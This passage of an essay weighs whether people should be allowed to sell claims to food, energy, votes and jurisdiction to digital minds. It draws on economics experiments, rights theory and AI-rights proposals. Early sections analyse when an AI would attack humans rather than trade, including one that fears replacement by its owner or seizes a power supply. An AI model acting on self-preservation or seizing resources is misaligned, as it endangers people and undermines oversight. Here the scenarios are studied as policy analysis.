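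Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing power, and a court could enforce the bargain because the stakes were small. In their model, each side gains 3 from each trade. That is far less than the 5,000 it could win by attacking at the start, but an attack can happen only once and trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001.

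This argument depends more on the AI's patience than they allow. They set aside discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth even 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of them never adds up to more than 5,000. With one trade a day, that means valuing a gain about 20% less for each year of delay. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are invented. Still, an AI that was in a hurry, or that expected its owner to replace it next year, might prefer attacking to trading, no matter how many trades were on offer.

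Trade doesn't remove the danger, even between patient players. If each side expects the other to trade, both should trade, but if either expects an attack, it should attack first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights early, while AIs are still easy to control, would show that humans meant to cooperate.

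They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade encourages peace between groups of humans, who need much the same things and can't copy themselves. But they concern ordinary commerce, such as trading shares, rather than people selling their homes or votes.

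### Whether peace needs everything to be for sale

The valley's buyout is a poor example of the trade Salib and Goldstein have in mind. They accept that trade in resources alone would keep the peace "only until the resources were reallocated". After that, humans would need to have something else that AIs want. If the residents took every offer, they would make 30,000 sales and then have only their labour left to sell. They would have $300 billion, but much of what they wanted to buy with it would by then belong to digital minds. To the buyers, the money would look rather like a debt they could cancel by getting rid of the residents.

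Leases would be much safer than a permanent sale. A digital community that rented the valley's land and energy would have a reason each year to keep its landlords alive and content. The peace argument therefore supports a right to trade land and energy, but it counts against selling them permanently all at once.

Salib and Goldstein hope that human labour will go on being worth buying. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but it makes sense to pay an accountant $300 because her half hour is worth $500. An AI that was better than humans at everything might hire people to look after its servers for the same reason, so long as it was short of something that people don't use, such as specialised chips. If it was short of energy, every worker would consume what it most needed, and its best move would be to seize the power supply. The two sides in the valley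 both need energy, so the argument is weakest there until the shortage ends. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end it by building fusion reactors.

Their argument also doesn't depend on a market in votes or government. They point out that US courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote in many elections. They make no firm recommendation about political rights for AIs, though they suggest that the law could bar AIs from investing in political influence or weapons. The valley's second offer looks like such an investment. The third would be worse, because whoever bought jurisdiction would control the courts that enforce every other contract. Residents who had leased out their land would have to sue their tenant in a court the tenant controlled.

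Other proposals for peace through AI rights also keep some things off the market. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the computing resources it needs to exist. These rights would be as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. If an AI's means of existence should be inalienable, it seems a human's claim to food should be too. AI rights can also have limits. Some experts fear that such rights would outlaw an emergency off-switch, but *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and feasible if AIs had rights.

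The peace argument does count against blocking too much. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, and will keep the peace only if it expects to get more that way. If humans held over 60% of everything and refused to sell or lease it, the AIs would do better to fight. Guaranteeing every human food, a home and a vote would probably take far less than 60% of a rich world's resources, so a society could protect these and still have plenty to trade.

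Another difficulty with using peace as a reason to sell is that the seller may be acting under threat. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to sue for harm because, if humans were free to destroy them, a human's offer would be more like a threat than a bargain. Likewise, if a resident accepts $10 million because she expects the digital community to take her land anyway, she is being paid for a forced transfer and has not really agreed to a buyout.

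## Whether offers of money change how people treat a claim: the experiments

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to make two sides less hostile. In some experiments, however, an offer of payment made people angrier, and in others it made them less willing to do something they were ready to do for nothing. These results also bear on the corruption objection, Anderson's and Sandel's view that paying for certain goods is the wrong way to value them. Part of that objection can be tested, because if payment degrades a good, people should treat the good differently once someone has put a price on it.

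### A waste site in Switzerland

In 1970 Richard Titmuss claimed that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty and makes them less willing to give, an effect now called crowding out. Economists generally predicted the opposite. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, recall that Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed that a payment simply adds to whatever altruism a donor already has, so a higher price should bring in more blood.

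Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested whether offers of money changed the willingness of Swiss people to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post, gives figures from two of their surveys. In one, of 305 residents, 50.8% would accept the site without payment, but only 24.6% with payment. In the other, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The offers went up to $8,700 per person, and the amount made no difference to acceptance.

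One explanation is that the residents who accepted the site unpaid did so out of civic duty, because the waste has to go somewhere, and that the offer of money made them see accepting it as a bad deal instead. Satz (2019), in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?*, adds that residents may have felt the offer was a bribe. She says that for someone who acts from duty, doing a thing for money is a different act from doing it for free.

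The offer may also have frightened people. A resident could reasonably infer that nobody would pay her thousands of dollars to live near something harmless. She would then have changed her mind about the risk without losing any civic spirit. The amount offered made no difference, but that result could fit either explanation. A larger sum might suggest a greater danger and also compensate for it better, so the two effects could cancel out. Residents who felt bribed might also refuse $8,700 as readily as $2,000. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell everyone that an independent body had set the same payment for every possible site, whatever the risk.

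The two explanations have different implications for the valley. If the digital community offers $10 million for a claim to local food, a resident may suspect that the buyer expects the claim to become worth far more. Refusing for that reason is ordinary bargaining caution and doesn't support the corruption objection. The civic explanation would matter most for energy. Residents who would give spare power to digital minds that need it to avoid shutting down might be reluctant to sell them the same power. The digital minds could then get more power by asking for it than by offering to pay, at least at prices like those in the Swiss survey. But $10 million might overcome that reluctance, and it is much easier to refuse a hypothetical payment in a survey than a real one.

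Swiss authorities still allow for payment. The country's energy office, the Bundesamt für Energie, describes compensation in *Faktenblatt Abgeltungen im Sachplan geologische Tiefenlager* as voluntary payments by those responsible for disposing of the waste, and negotiations over it are a step in choosing a site. The waste organisation Nagra applied at the end of 2024 for a licence to build a repository at Stadel, in the canton of Zurich, according to the office's invitation to a public meeting last month, *Informationsveranstaltung mit Bundesrat Rösti zum geologischen Tiefenlager* (2026). We can't tell from this whether the money made local people more or less willing to have the repository.

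### Late parents in Haifa

Crowding out can also affect the person who pays. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) studied Israeli nurseries where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. They counted late parents for four weeks, introduced a fine for twelve weeks, and then removed it. The study covered ten private nurseries in Haifa, six with the fine and four without, according to a summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center, also titled *A Fine Is A Price*. Gneezy and Rustichini found that more parents came late once there was a fine, and that the number did not fall after the fine was removed.

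The teachers had a claim to go home on time, and parents had mostly respected it. Satz suggests that the fine weakened the parents' sense that they should not take advantage of the teachers, so that they came to see lateness as something they could buy. This is much closer to what the corruption objection predicts than the Swiss result is, because the Haifa parents accepted the price and began to treat the claim as a commodity, while the Swiss residents turned payment down. The study also recorded what parents did, whereas the Swiss surveys recorded what people said they would do.

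Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation relies more on information. Nobody had agreed beforehand what would happen to a parent who was often late, so a parent might have worried about losing her child's place. She would have learned from a modest fine that the consequences were mild. She would still have known this after the fine ended, so the lasting change fits their explanation as well as it fits Satz's.

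A French city later fined late parents at its municipal nurseries, and lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and had justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. It tied the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude children as a last resort. The explanation about the staff may have preserved the parents' sense of obligation, while parents knew from the threat of exclusion that lateness could still have serious consequences. Since the city did both, we can't tell which mattered.

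Payment doesn't always displace other motives. Frey and Jegen (2001), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, surveyed many studies and found evidence that outside incentives sometimes undermine people's own reasons for acting and sometimes strengthen them. Satz also says that crowding out is not inevitable. Still, the lack of recovery in Haifa is a reason for the valley to be careful with its own experiments. If it allowed vote sales for three years and then banned them, residents might keep putting a dollar value on a vote.

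### Land, Jerusalem and the right of return

The closest experiments to the valley's offers concern land and political claims. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise over the claims they were asked about, and some said that their people should never accept a compromise, however great the benefit. The researchers called this latter group moral absolutists and said they held the claim as a sacred value. The absolutists included 46% of the settlers on the land, 54% of the students on both Jerusalem and the right of return, and around 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

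Each participant then read a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful concession. A random third read the deal alone, another third read it with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession by the other side added. The table gives one deal for each group.

| Group | What its side would give up | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
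| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States | Palestinians give up any claim to their right of return |
| Refugees | The right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States and the European Union | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year for ten years to each Palestinian family, from Israel | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

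The material benefit made absolutists angrier and increased their support for violent opposition to the deal. In the same survey, settlers and students who were not absolutists opposed the deal less when it included the benefit, as an economist would expect.

Symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' hostility. The odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students fell by about half, as did the odds that an absolutist refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Intense support for violence among absolutist settlers fell by three quarters. The researchers designed these concessions to have no practical value. For instance, the settlers' deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians would be renouncing a right they could not use under the deal. The concessions also didn't seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work.

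In one version of the settlers' deal and one of the refugees' deal, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of violence, and absolutists reacted to it as they did to money. This suggests that they objected to exchanging the claim at all, which in Agmon's terms is an objection to commodification in general, not just to cash. A resident who held her vote sacred would probably be no less offended by an offer of fifty years of healthy life than by an offer of money.

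Some of the anger may have been directed at the buyer, since few Palestinians would see a payment from Israel as neutral. But money from the United States, Israel's ally, also angered absolutists among the settlers. Participants may also have exaggerated their outrage so that their side would not seem easy to buy off. Those who were not absolutists had the same reason to exaggerate, yet they softened when the deal included money. Bluffing is still possible, because absolutists were classified by their own statement that no benefit would be enough, and people inclined to bluff might have said that too. The researchers assigned the deals at random but could not assign the sacred values, so absolutists may also have differed from the others in religion or politics.

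The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* gives a less flattering account of sacred values as partly a convenience. Someone who treats land as sacred doesn't have to work out what it is worth, just as someone who never drinks doesn't have to decide whether she has had enough. That would explain why people refuse quickly, but not why adding a payment makes them angrier than the concession alone did.

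The pattern appears beyond these three groups. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran's summary of work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians as well as Israelis and Palestinians. Offers backfired over Jerusalem and Islamic law, and also over claims that had no religious meaning to begin with, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. What people hold sacred can therefore be fairly new. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review that draws on the same line of research, warns that programmes to buy off committed fighters "could well backfire", though it accepts that people in such conflicts also weigh costs and benefits.

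These findings predict that some residents of the valley, though not necessarily most, would react to the third offer with fury, much as the Sioux have refused payment for the Black Hills. More than half the settlers, who had made their homes on disputed land, did not rule out giving up some of it for a great enough benefit. The students' deal offered only $10,000 per family over ten years, and nobody has tested how absolutists respond to a real offer of $10 million each.

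A digital community that wanted to avoid the backlash might do better to offer a symbolic concession than more money. It could acknowledge that the valley belongs to the residents, or apologise for any past wrongs. But Ginges and colleagues predicted that such concessions would work because each side would see the other lose something it held sacred. The residents might be unable to tell whether a digital mind holds anything sacred, or whether it loses anything by conceding beyond the time spent writing the sentence.

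### Taboo trade-offs and what people call them

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls exchanging something sacred for something secular, such as money, a taboo trade-off. In two of the five studies in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people who considered putting a price on a sacred value responded with moral outrage and with moral cleansing, which means doing something to reaffirm their own commitment to the value. *Reframing Sacred Values* notes that this kind of research has commonly relied on American college student volunteers, whereas its own surveys used random samples of Israelis and Palestinians, who are in a real conflict.

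Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that despite their outrage, people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when two dying patients need the only liver a hospital has. People find such choices painful but don't think it shameful to make them.

The tragic description may be correct for energy. If 120 existing minds will shut down without the power that one resident uses, the choice is between their lives and her security, not between something sacred and money. A resident who was outraged by the $10 million offer might see the matter differently, and would be right to, once she thought about who needed the power.

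Redescribing a vote sale would mostly be a sales technique. The community might call it a "governance transition" with a "participation dividend", but the residents would still have no say afterwards. Judging by Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a digital buyer would probably be good at choosing the least offensive description, so the residents' calm would be weak evidence that the sale was harmless.

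### Mice, leprosy and repeated offers

In the best-known experiment on markets and morals, by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in 2013, people could take money and let a mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been gassed. The experimenters bought and looked after the ones that participants saved. Of 124 people who made a single choice on their own, 46% took €10 and let the mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72% of the 36 sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, who describe the experiment in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), argue that Falk and Szech misread their result.

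But the people who bargained had ten chances to give in, while those who chose alone had only one. Bartling and colleagues tested the effects of bargaining and repetition separately in an experiment with students in Zurich. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not give 60 francs to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Repetition made participants more willing to take the money, and bargaining had almost no effect. In a single round, 41% of those deciding alone and 42% of those bargaining would accept ten francs or less. Over ten rounds, the figures were 69% and 75%, a difference small enough to be chance.

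The rise over ten rounds occurred partly because the researchers, like Falk and Szech, classified people by the lowest amount they were willing to accept in any round. About 60% of the people who decided alone ten times changed their price at least once. Of this group, 89% would take ten francs or less when judged by their lowest price, compared with 42% when judged by their highest, which is about the same as in a single round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who had behaved well in one round may have felt free to behave worse in another.

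A permanent sale works like that way of counting. A resident who refuses to sell her vote on nine anniversaries of the first offer and accepts on the tenth has sold it, despite her earlier refusals. In the experiment, by contrast, the researchers paid out on one round picked at random, so a single lapse usually cost nothing. The valley could protect residents by limiting how often anyone may ask them to sell. A ban on fraud or a check on a seller's income would not provide that protection.

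The Zurich experiment is weaker evidence about the corruption objection. People who decided alone were also choosing between money and a patient's surgery, so both groups were offered money. The experiment compared taking a payment with bargaining over one, which is closer to Agmon's marketization than to commodification. Anderson and Sandel could accept the result and still hold that offering money at all had changed how people thought about the patient.

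*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study of competition, has a similar limitation. Forty-five research teams each designed an online experiment to test whether competition affects moral behaviour, and 18,123 people took part. In one design, people moved sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the fastest of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. Across all the designs, competition made behaviour worse by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, under half of what researchers usually call a small effect. Most designs showed no clear effect, and two showed that competition improved behaviour.

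The variation between designs matters more here than the average effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that a single design picked at random could easily show a moderate harmful effect or a smaller beneficial one. The Haifa study also used a single design, with ten nurseries, so it would be unwise to infer from it alone how people treat claims in general. The large study is also limited, because strangers playing online for pennies may not behave like neighbours deciding who will govern them.

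### From a reaction to a wrong

The experiments make it fairly safe to predict that some residents of the valley would refuse to sell at any price, and that a few might become dangerous if the offers kept coming. The digital community therefore has a practical reason to be careful about what it offers to buy, and the valley has a practical reason to ban some offers even if the sales would be harmless.

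The anger of the people in these studies can't settle whether a sale would be wrong. Settlers and refugees both held sacred claims to land between the Jordan and the sea, and both were outraged by offers to buy them out. If outrage showed that people were entitled to keep what they claimed, both groups would be entitled to land that they could not both control. Their anger shows how much the claims meant to them, and a fair settlement should take that into account, but someone has to decide between the claims on other grounds.

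The lack of a reaction also proves little. Sandel's worry about corruption is partly that people will stop minding, and Layman's version of the objection doesn't depend on anyone being upset, so a critic of this kind doesn't need the Haifa result. Even if all the residents sold their votes cheerfully and kept praising democracy, the critic could still say that they had treated self-government badly, but would have to explain why without pointing to any change in them.

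The anger of absolutists also fits poorly with the corruption objection in one respect, because people who become furious at an offer have not begun to see their claim as a commodity. The offer may have made them less willing to give it up. Payment might change residents' values, but probably only those of residents who find the offer reasonable. Everyone in these studies was also dealing with other people or human institutions. No experiment has yet tested whether a resident would find an offer from a digital mind more insulting than one from a neighbour, or easier to accept because she and the digital mind have no history.

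## Subsistence: claims to the means of life

A resident's anger at an offer can't show whether the valley should forbid it. Few of the objections to buying votes apply to the digital community's first offer, $10 million for a permanent claim to local food, water and energy. People buy all three every day, and a sale by someone already rich passes most of Satz's tests. Perhaps the best reason to treat this claim as special comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that nobody can enjoy any other right without the means of staying alive.

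### Shue's argument

According to Shue, someone who has a right can justifiably demand that society guarantee her enjoyment of it against standard threats, meaning ordinary dangers that people can foresee and do something about. A right to attend political meetings, for example, is worth little if thugs are free to beat everyone who goes. Shue therefore calls physical security a basic right, one that people need in order to enjoy any right. He argues that hunger can stop people as effectively as thugs can. A starving woman can't make much use of a right to attend meetings, and whoever controls her food can tell her to stay at home. Shue therefore counts subsistence as a basic right too, and takes it to include clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and some preventive health care.

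A common objection is that a right to food makes other people pay, while a right to security only requires them to refrain from harm. According to *Wrong about Rights*, a hostile review in Reason, Shue replied that security rights also burden others, because somebody has to pay for the police. He thought every basic right creates duties not to deprive people of what the right covers, to protect them from others who would, and to help those who have already lost it.

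Thomas Pogge objected with the case of a kidnap victim whose captors beat and starve him. The victim has neither security nor subsistence, but Pogge thinks he still enjoys his right not to lose his nationality arbitrarily. Yonehara, in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, answers that the victim enjoys his nationality but doesn't enjoy it as a right. The reply seems correct, since the victim could do nothing if his government arbitrarily took his nationality away.

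The same distinction applies to a resident who sells her guarantee of food. With $10 million in the bank she will eat well, but she won't have food as a right, because nobody has to feed her if she loses the money. Shue wrote that trying to enjoy some other right by sacrificing a basic one is "quite literally self-defeating". That is true of someone who gives up her meals for a vote, but not of a seller who gives up the guarantee and stays rich until she dies. His argument shows what society owes her, but it doesn't by itself show that she may not give it up.

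Suppose, though, that she loses everything at seventy and asks the valley for food. If the valley feeds her, the digital community has paid $10 million for a claim she still has when it matters most. If the valley refuses because of the sale, it leaves her to starve, which Shue's third duty forbids. So his argument counts most directly against enforcing the sale on a seller who has nothing left.

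A ban on the sale then follows fairly easily. Her neighbours would have to pay for her meals although they got none of the $10 million, and she would have known that when she signed. For their own sake, they can refuse to allow such contracts. They could also let her sell on condition that part of the price buys her a new lifetime income that she can't sell, but that would also keep the minimum off the market.

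The ban on selling energy need only cover the energy a resident needs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, draw on Shue's idea of basic needs to argue that everyone has some claim to benefit from advanced technology. They admit that this argument weakens beyond a certain point and no longer applies once people's needs are met. Similarly, a resident who uses half her energy to heat a swimming pool can't appeal to Shue to stop the sale of that half, whether she is the seller or an objecting neighbour.

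Shue's reasoning is not specific to humans. If digital minds have rights, they need energy to enjoy them, so energy is a basic right for them too. By Shue's argument, the valley then has a duty to both groups, but the argument provides no rule for deciding who should go without if there isn't enough.

### This month's ration and all the others

Selling one month's ration is very different from selling the claim to every future ration. A resident who sells January's food and energy may have a miserable January, but she still receives February's ration. In Feinberg's terms, she has waived her right for a month without relinquishing it. A permanent sale includes the rations she would need in a famine, after a divorce or at eighty-five. The guarantee exists for those times, which are also the hardest for her to imagine when she signs.

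Even one month's ration can matter a great deal to a resident who has no other food or who also feeds her children with it. The United States makes it illegal to sell food stamps for cash, partly because taxpayers funded them to provide meals. But a ban on selling one month's ration is hard to justify for a resident who has other food at home.

Monthly sales would also give the buyers much of what they want, since digital minds need so little energy. But the residents would have to keep agreeing to sell, so the buyers would have energy without having a right to it. A permanent purchase would give the buyers that right but take it from the seller, who would then depend on others' agreement for energy. The valley could avoid this by guaranteeing the digital minds a minimum of their own.

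Shue gives an example of how temporary deals can hurt people who never sign them. The owner of the best land in a village grows about a quarter of the black beans sold there. A company offers him a ten-year lease and a salary if he will grow flowers for export, with equipment that lets him hire two men instead of six. Other landowners in the region accept the same deal, and the price of beans soars. The children of the four men who lost their jobs become severely malnourished, though nobody attacked them or took their land.

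Money from flowers can pay for imported beans, and a high price can encourage other farmers to plant them, but both take time and neither helps a family without wages this season. If most of the valley's residents leased their energy to digital minds, residents who depend on buying energy could face the same trouble. So the valley has to keep a reserve of food and energy that is neither sold nor leased, unless it can reliably bring in more from outside.

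### Laws that already block such sales

Both human rights covenants that the United Nations adopted in 1966 protect a people's means of subsistence. Article 1(2) of each covenant lets peoples freely dispose of their natural wealth and resources, subject to their obligations under international law, but it forbids depriving a people of "its own means of subsistence" in any case. This ban is aimed mainly at states, both foreign powers that take a people's resources and governments that sign away what their own people live on.

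Article 1 protects peoples, so it gives an individual very little. When the leader of the Lubicon Lake Band, an Indigenous community in Canada, complained about oil and gas development on its land, the UN's Human Rights Committee held in 1990 that an individual could not bring a claim under Article 1. One resident's sale of her ration would almost certainly fall outside the article. Ten thousand sales might come within it if the residents count as a people, which is doubtful, and if a people can be deprived of something that all its members agreed to sell. The word "own" would help the residents argue that cash is no substitute, because a valley with $100 billion and no food or energy supply has to rely on someone else's.

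American law is much more useful to an individual. Under section 407 of title 42 of the United States Code, nobody can transfer a right to future Social Security payments, and creditors generally can't seize the payments, with exceptions such as child support and federal taxes. A pensioner may spend this month's cheque on anything she likes or give it to her grandson, but she can't sell next year's cheques. This is almost the same as the distinction between selling one ration and selling all future rations. The section protects her from buyers and lenders, and from her own wish for a lump sum.

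Section 407 bars people from selling their Social Security benefits, but it does not stop Congress from taking those benefits away. The government deported Ephram Nestor in 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his old-age benefits under a law that Congress had passed after he left the party. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his benefits.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that a government paying everyone a basic income in a highly automated economy might likewise limit how much people could borrow against it. The limit matters because a resident who borrows $100,000 and promises the lender every future payment has effectively sold her basic income.

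### Selling $20,000 a year for $100,000

Suppose the valley pays each resident $20,000 at the end of every year, adjusted for inflation, and a resident of forty sells this claim permanently for $100,000. She invests the money, earns 5% a year after inflation, and keeps spending the same $20,000 a year.

| End of year | Savings with the year's return | Left after spending $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105,000 | $85,000 |
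| 2 | $89,250 | $69,250 |
| 3 | $72,713 | $52,713 |
| 4 | $55,348 | $35,348 |
| 5 | $37,116 | $17,116 |
| 6 | $17,971 | nothing, and she is $2,029 short |

Her money runs out at forty-six. If she lives to eighty, she goes without 34 payments, a total of $680,000. To replace the claim permanently, she would have needed either $400,000 earning 5% a year or a 20% annual return on her $100,000.

Selling may still make sense for her. If she owes $100,000 at 25% interest, the debt costs her $25,000 a year, and clearing it leaves her $5,000 a year ahead. But her real problem is the debt, and a rule like section 407 would let her default without losing her income. For a seller with no such debt, $100,000 is a terrible price. She may accept it only because not selling would leave her worse off this month, which would make the sale one of Walzer's desperate exchanges.

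One compromise is to let a judge decide whether each sale may go ahead. Accident victims in the United States often receive compensation in instalments, and nearly every state requires a court to approve the sale of those instalments for a lump sum. A judge can recognize that a price like $100,000 is too low, but she would have more trouble assessing the digital community's $10 million, because whether that is enough depends on future food and energy prices.

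At 5%, $10 million earns $500,000 a year, so at present prices the seller could live on a small part of the interest. If food and energy cost her $20,000 in the first year and their price rose by 10% a year faster than general inflation, the money would cover them for about seventy years. If the price rose by 50% a year, the money would run out in the sixteenth year. Buyers that can double their numbers in months could bid up the price of a fixed supply that quickly. Unlike a guaranteed sum of dollars, a guaranteed ration of food and heat would protect her from this. For the same reason, the valley should probably not let people sell the ration, even at a generous price.

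### Shares that people can sell

Some governments and reformers have tried to give everyone a share of productive wealth instead of a ration or a cheque. In Russia, from October 1992, nearly every citizen, including children, could get a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange their vouchers for shares in state companies, put them into investment funds or sell them for cash. Many sold, at times for less than half the face value. When the programme ended in 1994, managers and large investors owned much of the privatised companies.

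The cheap sales are weaker evidence of foolishness than they seem. Inflation was above 2,000% in 1992, so people badly needed cash, and a few shares in a factory that its old managers still ran might never pay anything. Some of the funds collapsed. A person who sold her voucher for groceries may have done better than a neighbour who invested his. The programme does show how quickly an equal distribution can disappear when people can sell their shares while they are short of money.

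The economist John Roemer proposed a way to prevent this in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Under his coupon socialism, every adult would receive the same number of coupons, which could buy shares in companies through mutual funds. A citizen could swap one fund for another, spend her dividends as she liked, and leave a badly managed company. She could not sell her shares for money, and they would return to the state when she died. The scheme applies Walzer's rule about keeping goods in their own spheres almost automatically, since coupons and money can't be exchanged for each other.

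Roemer mainly wanted to stop the poor from selling their shares to the rich, because a few large owners would then control the companies. Those owners would also have a stronger interest in letting factories pollute, for instance, because they would receive more of the profits. Trammell and Ho likewise suggest that concentrated control of capital may harm everyone else. A ban on share sales for this reason would apply even to a seller who got an excellent price. It would also need a rule like section 407, because a citizen could otherwise keep her shares in name and sign away all the dividends.

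In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a "universal basic compute" (Business Insider, *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, 2024). Everyone would get a slice of the computing power of GPT-7, then an imagined future model, to use, resell or donate. According to TechSpot, he gave no further detail. It isn't clear whether he meant that people could resell a month's computing time, which would be like selling January's ration, or sell the slice itself, which would be a buyout.

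In 2025 Sam Altman proposed giving everyone on Earth a trillion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. People could trade, pool or sell them. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him as saying that monthly cheques would not be good for people, and that he would want an ownership share to feel he was taking part in something that grows. Anyone who sold such a share permanently would lose that feeling along with the income. If the purpose is for people to take part, Roemer's rule suits it better than free resale.

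A share of computing power is useful to a human resident mostly for what it will buy, and she could sell it and still eat. A digital mind needs computing power to live and could soon stop running if it sold its share. If each received a share, Shue's argument would give the valley much more reason to forbid the digital mind to sell its basic share than to forbid the human to sell hers.

Later proposals leave citizens with less to sell. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold the assets and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. A citizen could not sell the fund's shares, but without a rule like section 407 she might sell her future payments. OpenAI calls its policy ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Ahead of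 massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reported this month that the AI companies had not settled who would benefit from their plans.

A government that sells off a public fund's shares can make the same mistake as the resident who sold for $100,000. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke criticise a separate plan of Altman's in which the largest AI companies would give the American government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. They describe it as a fund that runs out. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and the price rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then own nothing. That is roughly $4,100 for each of about 340 million Americans over the whole decade. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose returns now contribute more to the state budget than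 oil does.

### More claimants on the same fund

Residents could lose their subsistence even if nobody sold a claim. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to humans and to digital minds, which can copy themselves very quickly. They point out that the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live, towards what a digital mind needs.

Paying each of the valley's 10,000 residents $20,000 a year costs $200 million. Suppose 100 digital minds arrive with an equal claim on the fund, and their number doubles every month. After seven months there are 12,800 of them, and an equal payment would be less than $9,000 a year. Once there are 1.2 million, it would be about $165. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, a digital mind uses a 120th as much energy as a human. If its living costs are lower by the same proportion, it needs about $167 a year. The $165 payment would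 then cover nearly all of a digital mind's living costs for the year, but only three days of a human's.

Paying by benefit instead of equally would be worse for the residents. If the valley spent each dollar where it bought the most life, the $200 million would sustain all 1.2 million digital minds for a year and leave the humans with nothing. Under either rule, every resident would still have a claim that could not be sold.

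The digital minds might add to the fund by working and paying tax, but that would solve the problem only if revenue grew about as fast as their numbers. If unchecked copying drove wages down to the cost of running a digital mind, there would be little to tax. In a later paper, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

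Shulman and Bostrom see two solutions. Societies could favour humans over digital minds with equal moral status and greater need, or restrict how many digital minds anyone may create. They are wary of the first because people have often used similar privileges to justify oppression. To defend the second, they imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would surely limit the practice, perhaps by making prospective parents post a bond large enough to support each child.

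A bond looks affordable in the valley. At a 5% return, about $3,300 would provide a digital mind with $167 a year indefinitely, so bonds for 1.2 million minds would cost $4 billion. The community was prepared to spend $100 billion, 25 times as much, on the residents' claims to food, water and energy. But a bond in dollars, like a dollar income, may not buy enough energy if prices rise, so it would be safer for the creator to provide a lasting supply of power.

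The valley could also reserve for humans a fixed share of its resources that new digital minds could not dilute. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest several minimums for a good outcome, including at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person and, with less confidence, perhaps 10% of all resources and wealth for existing humanity. A fixed share guarantees people enough to eat only if the total is large enough.

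Requiring bonds for new digital minds does not help those that already exist without any provision. Their need is as real as the residents', but it is much cheaper to meet. Guaranteeing each of 1.2 million minds $167 a year would cost another $200 million, so the valley could support everyone for twice the original budget. It could not sustain this if the number of minds kept doubling every month, so it would have to require bonds for new copies before promising to support the existing ones.

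## Political standing: votes and citizenship

A promise to support everyone in the valley is only as secure as the government that makes it, so the residents' food depends partly on their votes. The case for banning sales is also strongest for votes, and it doesn't depend on thinking that votes are sacred. A resident's agreement to a price for her field is good evidence that the sale makes her better off. But if residents sell their votes, each can agree to a price that is sensible for her, and all of them can still end up much poorer.

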